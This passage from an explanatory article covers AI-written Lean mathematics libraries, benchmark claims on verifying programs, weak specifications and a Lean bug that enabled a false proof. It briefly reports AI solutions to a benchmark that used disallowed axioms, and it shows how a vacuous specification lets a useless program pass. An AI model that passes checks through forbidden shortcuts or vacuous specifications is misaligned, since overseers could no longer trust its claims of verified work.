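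| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | Integrated | Other Claude agents | Public code | None |
| Tau Ceti | No line count in its README | Integrated | AI reviewers, using human-written criteria | Yes, Apache licence | Lean Pool imports it |
| Lean Pool | 14.9 million lines | 406 separate projects | The authors, followed by a general AI review | Yes, Apache or MIT licence | None |
| Axiom's Stacks library | 16 million lines | Integrated | People, for `StacksCore` only | Public code | Possibly one proof, at Axiom |

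Tau Ceti is the only one of these libraries with known outside reuse. Lean Pool has made it a dependency and tells contributors to import its modules instead of copying them. In August, about a month after the launch, Reservoir's *TauCeti* page listed two packages that depended on it. This is modest evidence, because a project can list a library as a dependency and use very little of it. But it does mean that people elsewhere were willing to make their own code depend on AI-written mathematics.

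Tau Ceti is fairly safe for AI agents to build on because it publishes tagged versions that have passed a security audit. Most of these versions include compiled files, so users don't have to spend hours compiling the library themselves.

### Later uses of Axiom's library

Axiom's agents clearly reused their own work. The Stacks Project is so interconnected that they could hardly have translated its later chapters without importing the earlier ones. A researcher could use Axiom's dependency map to count how many lemmas support dozens of later proofs and how many support only one.

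One possible case of reuse within the company involves a theorem that Pierre Deligne first proved in 1974. Axiom announced a new proof of it in late November. If you multiply out the infinite product x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…, the theorem implies that the coefficient of xᵖ is at most 2p^(11/2) in size for any prime p. For p = 2, the coefficient is −24 and the limit is about 90.5.

Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that Axiom used its own library of formalized mathematics for this proof. The report doesn't name the Stacks library, and Axiom has other large formalizations, including the finite simple groups. The Stacks library is plausible because Deligne's original argument used a kind of cohomology that the Stacks Project covers at length, but Axiom's proof takes a different route and may not need that material. If the code imports the Stacks library, Axiom found a new use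 for it within four weeks.

Axiom's extension of the Riemann hypothesis, announced at the same time, uses the method that Levent Alpöge and Claude had found nine days earlier. Their proof had no conventional written version, so somebody at Axiom, or one of its agents, presumably learned the method from the Lean code. That would be an impressive example of one AI-assisted team understanding another's work, but it would pass the test of outside reuse only if Axiom's 1.33 million lines of code import Alpöge's.

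Nobody outside Axiom appears to have published work that imports the Stacks library, but Axiom Math released it only a month ago. A research paper in algebraic geometry usually takes much longer than a month, and few people in the field write Lean. Tau Ceti found outside users in about a month, though it had the advantage of coming from the organizations that look after Lean and Mathlib.

An early user would probably have an AI agent and a recent theorem to check. They would soon discover whether the library's definitions are general enough and whether an ordinary computer can load the parts they need.

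## From checked mathematics to checked software

Axiom's software business can succeed even if nobody imports the Stacks library, but it depends on the transfer premise, that a system which has learned to prove theorems can also prove that programs work. Menlo Ventures' *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026), the lead investor's announcement of the March funding round, explains why that would be valuable. Proving programs correct used to take PhD-level expertise and about 20 lines of proof for every line of code, so the market never grew beyond a few billion dollars a year. If AI makes the proofs cheap to produce, Menlo expects the market to cover all AI-written code that "has any consequence".

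Hong started with mathematics partly for economic reasons. In *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, an interview by Madrona, another of the company's investors, Hong pointed out that training data about hardware and software has commercial value, while mathematics is "kind of free". A model that learned from free mathematics and then applied the skill to hardware and software would be a cheaper way into those fields. There is also a technical reason to expect the skill to carry over, since in Lean a claim about a program is another theorem that the same kernel can check.

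### How to verify a program

To verify a program in Lean, you need a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, as well as the program itself and a proof that it meets the specification. Suppose we want a function that sorts a list of numbers, and we specify only that the output must be in order:

```lean
def InOrder (xs : List Nat) : Prop := xs.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def lazySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

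theorem lazySort_inOrder (xs : List Nat) : InOrder (lazySort xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a list as being in order if no item is larger than a later one. The program, `lazySort`, ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is that its output is always in order, which is true because an empty list has no items to be out of order. Lean accepts the proof, so `lazySort` is a formally verified sorting function even though it discards every item in its input.

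The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, InOrder (f xs) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs

theorem lazySort_fails : ¬ Sorts lazySort := by
  intro h
  have hlen := (h [1]).2.length_eq
  simp [lazySort] at hlen
```

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other, with the same number of copies of each item. If we had required only that the same numbers appear in both lists, a program that turned 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 would pass. The proof that `lazySort` fails uses the list containing only the number 1, because the output is empty and so can't be a rearrangement of it.

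A sorting program might take the items one at a time and insert each into its place among those already sorted. To verify it, you prove that inserting an item into an ordered list leaves the list in order and changes its contents only by adding that item. It follows by induction that the program works for lists of any length, whereas testing covers only the lists somebody tried.

But `Sorts` doesn't require the program to be fast. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one also meets the specification, and a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orderings. We could add a limit on the running time, but someone has to think of adding it.

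### Axiom's score on Verina

Axiom's main evidence for transfer from mathematics to software is its score on Verina, a set of 189 small programming problems in Lean. *Verina* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) supplies a description, a program, a specification and test cases for each problem. One problem is to remove the item at position k from an array. The specification assumes k is a valid position and requires the output to be one item shorter, with everything before k unchanged and everything after k moved one place to the left. The median program has nine lines and the longest has 38.

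Verina tests whether an AI system can write a program, write its specification, or prove that the two match. For the proof task, the system receives both the program and the specification. Hong reported that Axiom had solved 187 of the 189 problems. Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, the page for a podcast with Hong, describes this as a score on the proof task, but according to ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale*, a summary of Hong's remarks, Axiom's system also wrote the programs. In either case, the specifications were human-written, because Verina's proof scores always use those.

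The usual comparison makes the result look more exceptional than it is. Latent Space compares it with the 4.9% scored by OpenAI's o3, and Hong told Madrona that two specialized provers had scored 11–12%. Scores like these come from tests in the 2025 paper that gave each model one attempt per problem. When Ye and colleagues let models revise their proofs up to 64 times using Lean's error messages, the best rate rose to 20.1%.

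Newer systems are much closer to Axiom's. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that its prover settled 183 of the 189 problems. In May, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) announced a perfect score and said the benchmark's authors had confirmed it. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reported that EasyProver had also settled all 189. EasyProver, which comes mostly from Amazon, coordinates agents running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with no extra training.

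| System | Reported | Result on Verina | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | 4.9% proved in one attempt | Ye and colleagues |
| Goedel Prover V2 | 2025 | 11.2% proved in one attempt | Ye and colleagues |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | 2025 | 160 proved, 23 disproved | Harmonic |
| AxiomProver | First half of 2026 | 187 of 189 | Latent Space |
| Logical Intelligence's Aleph | May 2026 | 100% | Logical Intelligence |
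| EasyProver with Claude Fable 5 | October 2026 | All 189 proved or disproved | Ganguly and colleagues |

Harmonic disproved 23 of the benchmark's statements. If those were false, nobody could have proved more than 166, so Axiom's 187 must include some disproofs, come from a corrected version of the benchmark, or rely on programs that its own system wrote. In one of the disproved problems, the program had to pick the k most frequent numbers in a list and break ties by which number came first. The supplied program doesn't meet this specification for the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, in which 4 and 1 both appear twice.

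### How much of the skill transferred

Menlo calls the result transfer learning, saying that Axiom's model had no training in computers "or even code—only logic". This seems to conflict with ZenML's summary, in which Axiom starts from existing open models and prefers ones that can already write code. If the summary is right, AxiomProver had probably seen far more code than formal mathematics before Axiom trained it. Lean is also a programming language, so even a model trained only on Lean proofs would have learned something about code.

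Tests of older provers suggest that mathematical skill transferred only weakly to verifying code. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) compares general models with provers trained on large collections of formal proofs. According to figures Ganguly and colleagues collected from it, the provers solved 16–24% of Verina's problems in 128 attempts, against 11–20% for the general models. A system trained specifically to verify code solved 69%, though it also had a better way of breaking problems into parts. Logical Intelligence, which competes with Axiom, warns that training an agent to prove theorems doesn't give it general reasoning ability.

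EasyProver is better evidence for a limited kind of transfer. The same agents and tools that solved Verina also solved 669 of 672 past Putnam problems, so a good setup for one kind of proof can evidently work for the other. But Fable 5 is a general model, and we can't tell how much its mathematical training helped with software. The result also means that a company no longer has to train a specialized mathematics model to do well on Verina.

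Axiom's prover verified part of a customer's circuit that was too large for the industry's standard checking tools. The proof took only hundreds of lines of Lean, while most of Axiom's Putnam proofs took thousands. Hong told Madrona that Axiom could possibly have served that customer without winning the Putnam, though it was "quite fun".

### Harder programs

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Verina's problems are simple and self-contained, but recent models also do well on some harder benchmarks. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a set drawn from real software projects, or 89 excluding solutions that use disallowed axioms. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs,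 at a median cost of 92 cents each. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them.

Ganguly and colleagues wanted to find something EasyProver couldn't already do, so they had AI solve programming puzzles in Rust, a language used for fast, secure software. Aeneas, a tool Breitner also used for con-ron, translated the solutions into Lean, and another agent wrote specifications. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. The rate was 67% for puzzles rated easy and 38% for those rated hard.

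These proofs are harder partly because computers don't use the numbers that mathematicians do. The average of a and b, (a + b)/2, always lies between them, and proving this takes a line of algebra. But a 32-bit whole number can't exceed 4,294,967,295. If a and b are both three billion, each fits but their sum doesn't, so the program either stops or carries on with a wrong number. The prover has to show that no permitted input causes this. It also has to handle loops, data that changes while the program runs, and attempts to read past the end of a list.

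People have already used AI to verify much larger pieces of software. Slides published by Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. The work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had to come up with the new proof strategies.

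### Software without a specification

Bogdan Vasilescu objects that people can't always specify what it means for code to be correct, which is true of much of the software people use every day. He was thinking of systems like social media, which must cope with the behaviour of millions of users. For example, a developer can specify that a blocked user never sees your posts, but can't write a specification that ensures the feed is worth reading.

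Hong largely agrees, saying in the Latent Space interview that anything people can specify can be proved, but that "Humans are bad at specifying everything we want." Menlo's promise that Axiom will eliminate the risk of both wrong outputs and unforeseen attacks therefore looks much too strong. A proof rules out only the failures that the specification covers, and an unforeseen attack is one that nobody thought to specify.

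Even small programs are hard to specify. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short problems with human-written specifications. The audit found apparent errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Many of the faulty specifications left out a requirement, much like our first attempt at sorting. Claude wrote programs for 34 of the problems with faulty specifications and proved that each program met its specification.

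But AI agents had found the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, flagged 76 of the 81 entries that the final audit marked as flawed, and raised eight false alarms. This supports ZenML's account of Axiom's plan, in which an AI system proposes specifications and asks about cases the user may have forgotten. The user still has to decide what the program should do in those cases.

Some software and hardware do have agreed specifications. A chip's multiplication circuit must give the right product, and an encryption program must produce what the published standard requires. A compiler must produce machine code that behaves like the original program. Companies have verified such systems for years, but as Ye and colleagues point out, the cost has mostly limited verification to safety-critical work. Chips are an especially good market because verifying one takes, by Hong's estimate, three to four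 times as long as designing it and three to four times as many people.

The law can also provide a specification. Mehta mentions French researchers who used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Such software has to follow the rules that parliament and ministries wrote, even if they are long and full of exceptions.

Vasilescu's objection therefore limits the market without ruling it out. Even in an app that nobody could specify completely, it may be worth proving that a payment never goes through twice. Axiom can make a good business out of such cases, but they cover far less than all the world's AI-written code.

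### When the running program differs from the proof

Even a correct specification and a valid proof don't guarantee what happens when a program runs. An example is the string-slicing bug behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits published in September. The security firm found the bug while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6.

The bug affected a low-level function that extracts part of a text. Lean has a logical definition of the function, which the kernel uses in proofs, and separate compiled code, which programs run. If you asked for one byte at an astronomically large position, far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire text.

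Suppose a web service lets visitors request one character of a confidential document by position, if they have permission to see that part. Its developers prove in Lean that a position past the end returns nothing. The proof is valid and Lean's kernel has no bug, but a visitor who sends an enormous number as the position receives the whole document.

A mathematician can avoid this kind of problem by not using `native_decide`, the tactic that lets compiled code settle a step in a proof, but a programmer can't, because the compiled code is the product. Software therefore requires trust in more things than mathematics does, including the compiler, the runtime and the hardware. If the original program is in Rust, it also requires trust in the tool that translates it into Lean. Ganguly and colleagues checked the translation by running both versions on the same test cases, which is sensible but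 doesn't prove the translation correct.

The Lean developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the bug about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining mismatch five days later. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. It would have been very hard to trigger by accident, so it is a poor reason to give up on verified software. Proofs about compilers and runtimes can also narrow the gap, but they can't close it completely, because a proof about a program always depends on some description of the machine that will run it.

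### What a programmer gets from the Stacks library

Most software can't literally be built on Axiom's Lean code, though Swaminathan called it a substrate for agents to build on. A proof about a payment system needs lemmas about lists, databases and machine arithmetic, and the cohomology of schemes won't help with any of them. CSLib, a Lean library that Ye and colleagues cite, is much closer to what a programmer would need, since it aims to provide a foundation for computer science.

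The main exceptions are cryptography and error-correcting codes that use algebraic curves. Even there, a programmer usually needs detailed facts about a few specific curves, and a proof that the program does the arithmetic without overflowing. The Stacks Project's theorems are far more general. They might help prove that the mathematics behind a new encryption scheme is sound, but most of the work of verifying the program would remain.

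Axiom's methods are more likely than its library to be useful to programmers. AXLE can check a proof about a program just as it checks one about a scheme, and Hong was surprised by how many people use it for blockchain code. Running many agents in parallel on one connected body of code should also help with large software projects. Axiom can also train future models on the 16 million lines of proofs, which would help programmers indirectly if training on mathematics transfers to programming.

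The closest match to the Stacks work would be software whose specification is already a long, careful document, such as an encryption standard or a benefits law. Agents could translate that document into Lean much as they translated the book, and people would have to check the translation just as carefully. A mistake could be more serious than misleading mathematicians, because a mistranslated benefits rule could cost families money.

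### From software to science

Mehta reports that Axiom eventually wants agents to do science on verified foundations. Hong told Madrona that the route goes from mathematics and code to the control of physical systems, and then to everything else. The results on Verina and other benchmarks don't show whether this will work. As Latent Space points out, scientists have to check their hypotheses with physical experiments. Lean could confirm that a bridge will hold a given load if the steel is as strong as the engineers assume, but someone still has to measure the steel's strength.
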